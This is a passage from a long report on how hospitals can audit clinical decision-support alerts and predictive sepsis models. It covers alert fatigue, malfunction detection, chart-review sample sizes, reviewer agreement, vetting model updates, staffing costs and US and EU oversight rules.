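The Stanford result also gives an estimate of the harm from cutting alerts. If the hospital raised its threshold from 65 to 70, patients who score between 65 and 70 would lose their alert. About one in ten of them, on the central estimate, would have an emergency that the alert would have prevented. This estimate is rough because the comparison applies strictly to patients at 65, but it is a good reason not to assume that the alerts nearest the threshold are useless.

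### Getting more from each alert

A more accurate model can reduce alerts without this trade-off. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores on the same patients at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. With thresholds set so that the scores caught a similar share of deteriorating patients, positive predictive value ranged from 6.3% for Epic's Deterioration Index to 17.3% for a competitor, eCART. Epic therefore produced about 16 alerts for each true one and eCART about six, so switching could remove more than 60% of alerts while catching about as many patients. Edelson and Churpek helped to develop eCART, so independent replication would make the result more convincing. The two scores would also catch partly different patients, so eCART might miss some whom Epic would have flagged.

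For sepsis, the most promising results come from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins. It learns to recognise other illnesses that can look like sepsis. At clinicians' suggestion, the version used at one hospital also waits for a sign of organ dysfunction before it sends an alert. Like the delay on a bedside monitor, this wait avoids some false alerts, but the alert comes later in the illness.

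*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS sent 31,591 alerts over 469,419 hospital encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, most within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. TREWS had a sensitivity of 82%. In the Michigan study, the original Epic model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The studies defined a true alert differently, so the real difference may be smaller, but TREWS appears to have caught a larger share of cases with a smaller share of false alerts.

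Its effect on deaths is less certain. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out that nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. A doctor who confirms an alert promptly may be less busy, or may already suspect sepsis, and might have treated the patient just as fast without the alert. The study also compared quick responses with slow ones, so it can't show what would have happened with no alert.

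*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits TREWS's results largely to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it. Staff at one health system, by contrast, acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. But according to the commentary, the two tools also differ in their data, their definition of sepsis and the support they received, so a hospital can't expect the same result just by consulting its nurses.

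### Counting the patients who were missed

The main objection to cutting alerts is that some of them work. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower in emergency departments that used sepsis alerts. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that when deterioration alerts went out, doctors were 43% more likely to escalate a patient's care and the patient was less likely to die. Removing alerts like these may lead to more deaths.

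But excess alerts also cause staff to miss patients. The Philadelphia nurses responded more slowly after many useless alarms, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) cites median delays of seven to ten minutes in responding to alarms for possibly life-threatening conditions on children's wards. If nurses at UCSF reached the bedside even a minute sooner because the monitors were quieter, patients would gain far more than the 11 seconds they lost. That would be a good argument for the change, but it depends on how quickly nurses respond now, and Horton gives no response times.

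A hospital can't establish whether cutting alerts is safe by watching its overall death rate. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 patients die, and removing some alerts raises this to 11. The hospital would need about 160,000 admissions before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take most hospitals many years, so finding no increase in deaths after a three-month pilot is almost no evidence that the change was safe.

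Checking only the patients whose alerts were removed is much easier. A hospital can keep the old rule or threshold running silently and find out what happened to the patients it would have flagged. UCSF could do this for oxygen alarms, starting with patients whose readings now spend hours between 88% and 92% without an alarm.

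## How would a hospital audit its alerts?

A hospital can test one change to one tool by following up patients who no longer get an alert. A full audit also covers the alerts the hospital has kept, so it starts with a list of them.

In 2023 a five-person team at the Mayo Clinic, which has hospitals in several US states, drew up such a list from the clinic's health record. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports about 3,125 alerts in the hospital setting, nearly half of them interruptive. These alerts generated 51.1 million events in six months. Of those events, 92.7% came from alerts that were passive or never appeared on a screen, and the other 3.7 million were interruptions.

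The health record won't contain every alert. The Mayo team notes that laboratory, radiology and pharmacy systems may have their own interruptive alerts. A hospital should also include alerts from its bedside monitors. For each alert, the list should also include the name of someone who can change it. At Mayo, it was unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for improving an alert once it was in use.

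### What the log needs to contain

The auditor next extracts the logs. A count of pop-ups and clicks is enough to calculate an override rate, but an audit needs more.

| Field | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Alert name, software version and threshold | To match a change in volume to a change in the tool |
| Patient, hospital stay and time | To group repeated alerts about one patient |
| The score, order or test result that set off the alert | To judge the alert on the information available at the time |
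| Whether the alert interrupted, appeared passively or never appeared, and why | To count the alerts that the software suppressed |
| Who received it, with their role and unit | To calculate alerts per clinician |
| The response, the reason given and the time taken | To separate real action from a click |
| Orders over the next two days | To check what the clinician did afterwards |
| Scores of patients who had no alert | To choose charts in which to look for missed cases |

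Suppressed alerts are easy to leave out of an audit. If a hospital's sepsis alerts fall by a third, there may be fewer patients with sepsis, or the software may be suppressing more repeat alerts. An auditor can't tell which from a log of displayed alerts alone. If the log includes suppressed alerts, the auditor can distinguish the two and also check whether any suppressed alert would have been a timely warning.

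The response field needs several values. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* counts a response only if the clinician did something substantive, such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis, and not if they just acknowledged, deferred or dismissed the alert. An auditor can't make this distinction if the log records both acknowledgements and orders as "accepted".

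The auditor then chooses a denominator that suits the decision, such as alerts per shift for workload or alerts per 100 orders for a drug rule. The best denominator for checking whether an alert still works is usually the number of patients who qualify for it. If a clinic sees half as many two-year-olds as last year, its reminders about them should also halve, and only the rate per child will show that nothing is wrong.

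### What counting can catch

A chart of daily alerts is easy to make and can expose serious faults without anyone opening a patient's record. The best evidence comes from *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016), which investigated four alert failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. To estimate the size of each failure, the team fitted a line to the alert's daily counts in normal periods, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends. They then compared the actual count during the failure with the predicted count.

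| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule still used the old one | Over three years | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | A software upgrade made them fire for the wrong patients | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
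| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | A drug-classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

Users quickly reported both surges. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders to order a mammogram and a Pap smear. But missing alerts are much harder for users to notice. Wright discovered the amiodarone fault by chance while demonstrating the software. His team then plotted all 201 active alerts, and the lead reminder stood out because it had stopped in 2009 and restarted in 2011, while similar reminders for children of other ages had continued normally.

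The number of missing alerts overstates how many children went without a reminder, because the software generated the lead alert again whenever a new user opened the chart. Even so, Massachusetts law requires lead testing, and checking one graph each month could have revealed the fault within weeks.

The investigation also showed why a log needs a history of changes to each rule. Staff were supposed to enter every change by hand in a separate database, which had no entry for the lead rule since 2006. The system also kept an automatic log, but a fault made it impossible to put the entries in order. The team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

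Other hospitals seem to have similar problems. In a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers had seen at least one malfunction. Users' reports had helped 24 of them find malfunctions, while only six had found any by reviewing reports on the alerts' performance. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are. But Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns across organisations and record systems.

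### What counting can't catch

A fault that develops slowly may not stand out on a chart. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, and the alert fires only after a patient has taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year after the change. The number of alerts then fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones, and over the whole period it was 29% below the expected level. The Mayo team looked for alerts whose frequency had at least doubled or halved, and could easily have missed this fault.

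Counting alerts won't help a hospital find one that has been wrong since its first day. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in how alerts handled the route by which a patient takes a drug. Some caused false alerts, and others prevented alerts that should have fired. If a hospital builds a rule with the wrong list of routes, the daily count may stay steady for years.

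A count also doesn't show what caused it. At Mayo, 11 alerts produced almost half of all overrides. Eight were stable, and three had risen sharply. One of the three, which surged in April 2023, warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Technical staff found no fault in the software. Interviews suggested that the surge came from the end of universal masking for COVID-19, combined with a design that sent the same alert to infection-control administrators and bedside nurses. The nurses thought this kind of surveillance was outside their job, and many of them were new.

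The team recommended sending the alert silently, and only to the administrators. That may well be right, but the audit didn't use patients' records, so the team couldn't tell how many alerts were correct. If many patients were in the wrong kind of isolation, the redesign would take a useful warning away from the person at the bedside.

### How many alerts to read

The number of charts an auditor has to read depends on how precise the answer needs to be. For a proportion such as positive predictive value, the usual formula is

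n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of alerts to review, p is the value the auditor expects, and d is the acceptable margin of error. The 1.96 gives 95% confidence.

If a sepsis alert has a positive predictive value near 12%, like the one at Michigan, an auditor needs 3.84 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.0025, or 163, alerts to estimate that value to within five percentage points. If the value is near 50%, the same margin requires 385 alerts, the most the formula gives for that margin. An auditor who doesn't know what value to expect can plan for 385, or read a few dozen charts first to get a rough estimate.

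Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of charts a hospital has to review. Estimating the 12% to within 2.5 points would take 650 charts. A hospital that wants to compare older and younger patients with the same precision needs a full sample from each group.

The formula assumes that alerts are independent, but repeated alerts about one patient are not. If a patient with chronic low blood pressure sets off four false sepsis alerts in a day, the auditor has learned about only one patient. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of alerts per patient and r is how strongly the verdicts on one patient's alerts resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With four alerts per patient and an r of 0.5, the multiplier is 2.5. A sample of 163 alerts is then only as precise as 65 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from five points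 to nearly eight.

The simplest method is to pick patients at random and review one alert for each. If reviewers always choose the first alert, the results describe only first alerts. To learn what a nurse experiences over a whole shift, a hospital should choose one of each patient's alerts at random and give more weight to patients who had more alerts.

### Looking for the patients the tool missed

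To find missed cases, the auditor also needs a sample of patients who had no alert. Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that no more than 0.5% of these patients are missed cases. The auditor would then need to read 598 charts and find no missed cases. If the true rate were 0.5%, each chart would have a 99.5% chance of containing no missed case, and the chance of finding none in 598 charts would be just under 5%.

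If the auditor finds one missed case, the requirement rises to about 950 charts in total, with no second missed case. Even good tools will often fail the 598-chart audit. If the true rate is 0.2%, well within the limit, the auditor has only a 30% chance of finding no missed cases in 598 charts.

A poor tool can pass this test when the disease is rare, because the missed-case rate depends on how common the disease is. In the New York study of children's emergency departments, sepsis occurred in about 0.11% of visits, so a tool that never fired would have missed every case and still met the 0.5% limit. At Michigan, by contrast, about 5.4% of the hospitalisations without an alert involved sepsis, so a review of 598 charts would have found around 32 missed cases. A hospital should set the limit well below the rate of the disease, or measure sensitivity directly.

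Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the formula now applies only to patients who have the disease. To estimate a sensitivity of 33% to within five points, the auditor needs 340 patients with sepsis. At Michigan's rate of 66 per 1,000 hospitalisations, the auditor would have to read more than 5,000 random charts to find them. Each chart also takes longer to review, because a missed case could have occurred at any point in the stay, whereas a reviewer judging an alert can concentrate on the hours around it.

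Auditors can reduce the work by starting with patients who probably had the disease, such as those with a sepsis diagnosis or an emergency transfer to intensive care, and checking whether an alert came in time. This is a sensible first step, but it misses patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, and an alert could help them most. A better compromise is to read many charts with scores just below the threshold and fewer with very low scores, then weight the results to represent all the hospital's patients.

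### Judging the alert and the response separately

An auditor reviewing charts has to judge whether each alert should have appeared and whether the clinician responded well. McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2011) assess these separately in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*. They tested the approach at Vanderbilt on alerts about patients whose kidney function had suddenly worsened while they were taking a drug that can harm the kidneys or that the kidneys clear.

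McCoy (2010), in *Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury*, describes the review in detail. Kidney specialists first decided whether the alert was clinically relevant and, if so, whether it needed a response within 48 hours. They then judged what the clinician had done and recorded what they would have expected. These were the verdicts on 487 alerts:

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
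|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate alert** | 317 | 74 |
| **Inappropriate alert** | 88 | 8 |

Each cell calls for a different action. The 74 cases in which clinicians responded badly to a good alert suggest a problem with how the alert appears or who receives it. The 88 cases in which they responded well to a bad alert suggest a problem with the rule that triggers it. In the remaining eight, both the alert and the response were bad, and these deserve a close look because the alert may have caused the mistake.

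An override rate doesn't show whether clinicians later changed their decisions. Clinicians initially overrode 82% of the alerts but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours, according to HealthExec's report on a *JAMIA* study. A doctor can also cancel an order after an alert and later repeat it, so the auditor needs the later orders whether or not the doctor overrode the alert.

The reviewers also recorded why alerts were inappropriate. In 29 of the 96 inappropriate alerts, the doctor had already adjusted the dose, and in 9 the patient was on dialysis. Software could check for both if staff record them in a form it can read. In another 31, the change in kidney function was temporary, which is much harder to know at the time.

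Two kidney specialists each reviewed 200 patients. They had 100 patients in common, so together they covered 300 and could still measure how often they agreed. A third specialist helped to settle disagreements. The reviewers had already practised on several batches of 10 to 15 cases, rewriting the instructions as they found sources of confusion.

Despite this preparation, agreement was modest. The reviewers agreed on 85% of alerts and 78% of responses, but the kappas were only 0.46 and 0.37. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Because most alerts were judged appropriate, two reviewers who gave that verdict just as often, but at random, would have agreed on about 72% of alerts, so the observed 85% was only about 13 percentage points better than chance.

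In other studies, reviewers of overrides agreed far more closely. McCoy attributes much of the disagreement at Vanderbilt to the lack of any accepted standard for prescribing these drugs when kidney function is changing. One specialist might act on a test result when another would want to repeat the test first. A consensus produces a single number but doesn't remove this uncertainty. The five-point margin in the sampling formula covers only chance variation in which charts the auditor picked, and a different pair of specialists could change the result by more than that.

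### Deciding what to do, and checking again

A hospital should decide what result would lead it to change a tool before it chooses the sample size. Suppose it plans to withdraw any sepsis alert with a positive predictive value below 10%. It reviews 163 alerts and finds 20 true ones. The estimate is 12%, but the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 17%, so the true value could be on either side of the threshold. The hospital can review more alerts, or accept in advance that a sample of 163 will only identify tools that are clearly above or below the threshold.

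Finding problems doesn't guarantee better care. McCoy also ran a randomised trial in which a pharmacist checked kidney patients daily, using a dashboard that showed their alerts, orders and test results together, and made recommendations. Doctors didn't change the drugs significantly sooner, and patients had about as many adverse drug events as those without the extra monitoring. The trial tested help with individual patients, not repairs to the alert's rule, so it doesn't show that audits are useless, but it does suggest that a hospital should measure the effect of anything it does in response to an audit.

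To audit a change to an alert, a hospital needs the same measures from before and after the change. When Duke's health system changed the format of one alert, Douthit, Musser and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, compared the 19 weeks before the change with the 19 weeks after. They measured alert fatigue, clinicians' behaviour and whether staff completed the task, and checked each clinic separately. With only one of these measures, they might have mistaken fewer clicks for an improvement.

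### When the software changes

An audit describes the version of the tool running at the time. The manufacturer may then update it, sometimes without a regulator examining the particular change. In the United States, a manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan that sets out which changes it may make and how it will test them. Changes within the plan need no new application.

Regulators increasingly expect monitoring to continue after approval. Lawrence Tallon, who runs the UK's medicines and devices regulator, said on 6 October 2026 that AI devices would need constant monitoring as well as a single safety check beforehand, according to Agência Brasil's *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026). The UK government plans to publish a full timetable by spring 2027.

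Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden have proposed a procedure for deciding whether to accept an update. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, test each new version on a fixed set of patients that the developers never use for training. They also test the version already in use on the newest batch of patients. The new version gets one of four verdicts:

- **Approve**, if it passes every check.
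- **Conditional approval**, if the patients have changed somewhat or there are concerns about fairness, in which case it needs extra monitoring.
- **Clinical review**, if its accuracy is borderline or has fallen too far below that of the first approved version.
- **Reject**, if it falls below a safety limit.

A separate alarm warns that the version in use may no longer be safe. This is useful because rejecting an update can seem cautious even when the old model is failing too. The alarm can also accompany an approval, to signal that the hospital should switch soon.

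The team tried the procedure on past records of 20,336 intensive care patients, using a simple sepsis model that they retrained as new batches arrived. Under the rules, eight of the 11 versions were approved, one was approved conditionally, one was sent for clinical review and one was rejected. The rejected version caught 43% of sepsis cases, below the minimum of 65%. The alarm went off twice, once for an approved version and once for the rejected one.

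This shows that the rules can produce every verdict, but not that they would protect patients. The model used data from each patient's entire stay, including any recorded after sepsis began, so it wasn't really predicting sepsis. The researchers call the trial a proof of concept and the thresholds illustrative. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* reports the study's publication in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026 and adds that AEGIS supports decisions but has no authority to approve a device.

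The preprint's illustrative thresholds would also let a sepsis model avoid clinical review while wrongly flagging 40% of patients without sepsis. At Michigan's sepsis rate, that would mean about 370 false alerts per 1,000 hospitalisations, more than twice as many as the original Epic model produced. The team tracked positive predictive value but set no minimum for it. A hospital that uses the framework should add a limit on alert volume.

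The preprint's rules for detecting change also have a gap. They are based on the share of the model's inputs that look significantly different from before. A share between 30% and 70% counts as a minor change, and anything above 90% counts as major. If 80% of the inputs had changed, that alone would trigger neither extra monitoring nor an alarm. A hospital can easily fix this, but the gap is a good reason to test any set of automatic rules on invented cases before relying on it.

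Even with AEGIS, someone has to establish which patients actually had sepsis. The fixed test set needs reliable labels, and so does each new batch if the hospital wants to know how well the current version performs. Changes in the inputs take less work to detect, but they indicate only that accuracy may have changed.

### Could a language model read the charts?

Automation could make these audits much less work. *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* (McCoy, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) proposed a dashboard with predictive models to help reviewers judge alerts and responses. Language models can go further by reading the notes and judging every alert. In TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University recommends that health systems automate recurring checks because developers revise language-model tools so often.

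However, reading more charts doesn't correct a reviewer's errors. Suppose a language model correctly labels 90% of true alerts and 90% of false ones. If the real positive predictive value is 12%, its estimate will be about 20%, whether it reads 200 charts or 200,000. Almost half of the alerts it labels as true will be false.

The hospital can correct the result if it knows the language model's error rates, but it needs human reviewers to measure them. Reviewers would need to read about 139 charts of false alerts to estimate a 10% error rate on those alerts to within five percentage points. Within that margin, the corrected predictive value could be anywhere from 6% to 17%. Having people read 163 charts without the model would give an estimate about as uncertain, so the model saves reviewers almost no work on a single estimate. It saves them more when the hospital repeats the audit every month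 with the same tested model.

The language model saves doctors much more reading when they search for missed cases. If 50 of 10,000 patients without an alert had sepsis, the model, with the same error rates, would pick out 1,040 charts, including 45 of the missed cases. Doctors who read those charts would find about nine times as many cases as in 1,040 charts chosen at random. They should also read a random sample of the charts the model did not pick, to learn what it tends to miss.

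A language model also can't recover information that nobody wrote down. Human reviewers have the same problem, and at Vanderbilt the specialists sometimes had to guess why a doctor had chosen a drug. If the alert also comes from a language model, the model reviewing it may make the same mistake, especially if both rely on the same misleading note. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that the alert was right.

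A hospital can test for this by giving the language model charts that two specialists have already judged independently. The model should nearly always agree with the specialists when they agree with each other. When they disagree, as they did on about a fifth of the responses at Vanderbilt, there is no correct answer for the model to match, and the hospital has to choose a standard before either clinicians or the model can apply it.

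## Do hospitals have the staff, data and authority to do it?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they check it, but many don't keep checking all of it after launch. The main evidence is an annual American Hospital Association survey funded by the US government. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals that had it, 79% evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models after launch, and 58% did so for all or most of them.

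| US hospitals, 2024 | Use predictive AI | Users that monitor all or most models after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% |

Large hospitals monitor more than small ones, but belonging to a hospital system matters more than size. A 50-bed hospital in a large system can probably use the system's analysts, while an independent hospital has to find its own.

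These figures probably overstate how well hospitals monitor their models. A hospital could report monitoring whether it read hundreds of charts or glanced at a vendor's dashboard once a year. The survey also counts billing and scheduling models, so it doesn't show how many hospitals monitor their alerts. 18% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital monitored its models, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's health IT.

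*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but included hospitals whose models run outside the health record. It counted checks for accuracy, checks for bias and checks after launch. About a third of hospitals with predictive models did none of these for most of their models. Of that third, 28% already had a language model in their health records.

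An earlier study, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, is often cited as showing that hospitals neglect testing. Healthcare Dive reports that the study found 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those users tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias. The 61% probably leaves out hospitals that tested only some of their models, because in Chang and colleagues' figures for 2023, 63% of users had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 80% had tested at least a few.

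Hospitals were more likely to test predictive AI models locally if they built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong's team suggested reasons other hospitals don't, including cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that testing isn't required (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

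### Testing before launch

Hospitals seem more willing to test a tool before launch than to monitor it afterwards. The Pittsburgh health system UPMC and the research firm KLAS surveyed 25 health-system executives, and 92% said their organisations evaluated outside vendors' AI tools before using them (UPMC Enterprises, *Validation and Trust*, 2026). Some ran formal test cases, and others relied on a small pilot.

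Only 11 of the 25 had somewhere to test such tools on data, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*. Some executives said testing was difficult when the AI was built into a vendor's platform. This problem could be common, since in the government's survey, 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of it from their health record vendor.

With only 25 respondents, these percentages are very rough. Even if the executives had been a random sample, 11 out of 25 would be consistent with anything from about a quarter to two-thirds of health systems. UPMC promotes its own platform for testing AI in the same announcement, so it has a reason to emphasise the shortage.

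A test before launch would not have warned Michigan's nurses about the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020, because the software hadn't changed. A silent test, in which the tool runs without showing staff its alerts, also can't show how they will respond. Hospitals need to test these tools before launch and monitor them for as long as they are in use.

### How many reviewers would a hospital need?

Auditing one tool with the sample sizes worked out earlier, 163 alerts and 598 patients who had no alert, means reading 761 charts. At ten minutes each, that takes about 127 hours. A hospital that audits 30 tools every quarter would need about 15,200 hours of reading a year, or about 8.5 full-time reviewers if each works 1,800 hours.

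Charts of patients who had no alert take longer to read. If each took 20 minutes, the hospital would need 15 reviewers. The estimate of 8.5 reviewers is also based on one person reading each chart. If a second reviewer read a third of the charts, as happened at Vanderbilt, the hospital would need about 11. Many of them would have to be doctors, nurses or pharmacists, whom the hospital also needs for patient care.

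Few hospitals will hire a team of that size, but they don't need to audit every tool equally. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, suggests asking how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. Suppose the hospital audits its five riskiest tools every quarter and another ten once a year, and looks only at alert counts and staff complaints for the remaining 15. It then does 30 audits a year instead of the 120 needed to audit every tool quarterly.

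Hospitals that use the same tools can reduce the work further by sharing it. If ten hospitals each read a tenth of the charts, each would spend about 380 hours a year on reading, or roughly one day a week for one person.

| Arrangement | Full audits a year | Hours per hospital | Full-time reviewers per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 tools every quarter | 120 | 15,200 | 8.5 |
| Tools ranked by risk | 30 | 3,800 | 2.1 |
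| Tools ranked by risk, ten hospitals sharing | 30 between them | 380 | 0.2 |

A hospital could easily have put Boston's faulty lead-test reminder in its lowest-risk group, so low-risk tools still need a monthly alert count, although that won't catch every fault.

When hospitals share an audit, each learns less about how the tool performs on its own patients. If ten hospitals split the work, each would read only about 16 of its own alerts. Even if the tool's positive predictive value were 12% everywhere, a hospital would have a 13% chance of finding no true alerts among its 16, and it couldn't tell whether this was chance or the tool had stopped working there. The combined results would show the tool's average performance, which could hide very bad performance at one hospital.

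Some sharing avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on people reading charts. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), describes a registry run by the American College of Radiology. Hospitals automatically send it results from certain AI tools, and it returns findings about each hospital and about broader trends. This should work best where software can establish whether the tool was right. For sepsis, where the diagnosis is often disputed, someone would still have to read the charts.

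Chart reading is only part of the cost. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard Law School professor, said people at major hospital systems had told him that vetting a complex new algorithm and how a hospital implements it can cost $300,000 to $500,000 (Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*). This figure is second-hand and applies to complex tools, and a simple drug alert would cost far less. But if five of the hospital's 30 tools were that complex, vetting them would cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million before any monitoring began.

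### Too few people to check every output

A hospital that can't afford auditors may not be able to rely on clinicians to catch a tool's mistakes as they work. At a conference in April 2026, several hospital leaders doubted that clinicians would do this, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Sri Adusumalli, the chief health information officer of Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, said that people are terrible at watching over algorithms, that relying on them for safety is unsustainable, and that there are "not enough humans".

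Michael Pfeffer, Stanford Health Care's chief information officer, said that having a person check everything was neither feasible nor always necessary. He said doctors increasingly trust AI and won't check every summary and citation. He thought people mattered most when somebody had to act, for example by giving fluids to a patient whom the software had flagged as deteriorating. The case of Hart's patient in Nevada, who had a dialysis catheter, shows why somebody has to check whether fluids are a good idea before giving them.

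Hospitals also need enough staff to act on correct alerts. At Jefferson Health, also in Philadelphia, staff developed AI that searched a year of MRI scans for signs of neurological disease so that they could bring patients back in. Luis Taveras, Jefferson's chief digital officer, said the answers were good but the team was too small to handle them all. Pfeffer's remedy is to estimate staffing needs before launch. If Stanford were considering a tool that reads heart ultrasounds, it would first work out how many more cardiologists it would need.

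These are remarks by three executives, not measurements. But they fit the evidence that staff respond to fewer alerts, or respond more slowly, as alerts multiply. If clinicians can't check every output, a hospital depends more on its audits, but the same staff shortage makes audits harder to do.

### Who has to monitor the tools?

In the United States, nobody is clearly required to do this kind of audit. In September 2025 guidance, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, advised hospitals to set up a governance structure, validate and test their AI tools regularly, watch for bias and keep the hospital's board informed. They said monitoring should be more frequent for tools that affect clinical decisions. A hospital can use its existing quality and safety teams for this work, and can get monitoring from a vendor if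 the contract provides for it.

The guidance is voluntary, and so is the certification that followed in June 2026, which covers how an organisation monitors AI, among other things (Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). In July, New Jersey's largest health network became the first to earn it, which the network presents as recognition of its safeguards (Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026)). The certification doesn't cover individual tools, so a certified hospital could still have a sepsis alert that is nearly always wrong.

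Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that courts may use guidance from respected bodies, even if it is voluntary, to decide what counts as reasonable care. A doctor sued over an AI error could argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool. A hospital that had never been able to afford the checks would then be in a difficult position, though a court might take its limited resources into account.

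In its 2026 guidance on decision support, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves much of the checking to clinicians. Palmieri and colleagues add that the agency concentrates its enforcement on AI that works without a doctor's involvement. This makes sense if doctors actually review the recommendations, but it offers little protection if Adusumalli is right that people monitor algorithms poorly. In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, which may eventually lead to firmer requirements.

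Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. An organisation that has reason to think the system poses a serious risk must suspend its use and tell the developer.

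Article 26 nearly meets the conditions for effective oversight set out at the start, since it requires authority and skill as well as a person's presence. But it doesn't specify how many alerts one person can oversee or how many charts a hospital must read. Hospitals also have more time to prepare. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and the later one to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices.

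### What vendors have to disclose

A hospital needs some facts that only the vendor has, such as which patients it trained the model on and how it defined the disease. Different definitions of sepsis explained much of the gap between Epic's accuracy figures and Michigan's.

US rules have required developers of certified health records to disclose such facts for the predictive tools they supply. The disclosures are often called model cards, and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. A final rule known as HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes both this requirement and developers' duty under the certification programme to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

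The government estimates that the whole rule will save more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs (The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026)). The American Hospital Association, whose members would read the model cards, had asked to keep the model card requirement (TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*). A model card can't replace an audit, because it describes how a tool performed somewhere else. But without one, a hospital may have to review charts to find information the developer could have provided in a page.

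Developers may still have duties under FDA rules, nondiscrimination law and their contracts with customers, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. For many hospitals, the contract will matter most. The Joint Commission and its partner recommend asking a vendor how it tested the tool and checked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. They also recommend agreeing on who will monitor the tool. To audit alert volume, a hospital should also ask for a log that includes suppressed alerts and for notice of any update that might change how often the tool alerts.

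A large health system can refuse to sign without these terms, but a 25-bed rural hospital has much less bargaining power and is also less able to work out the answers itself.

### Does every hospital need its own review?

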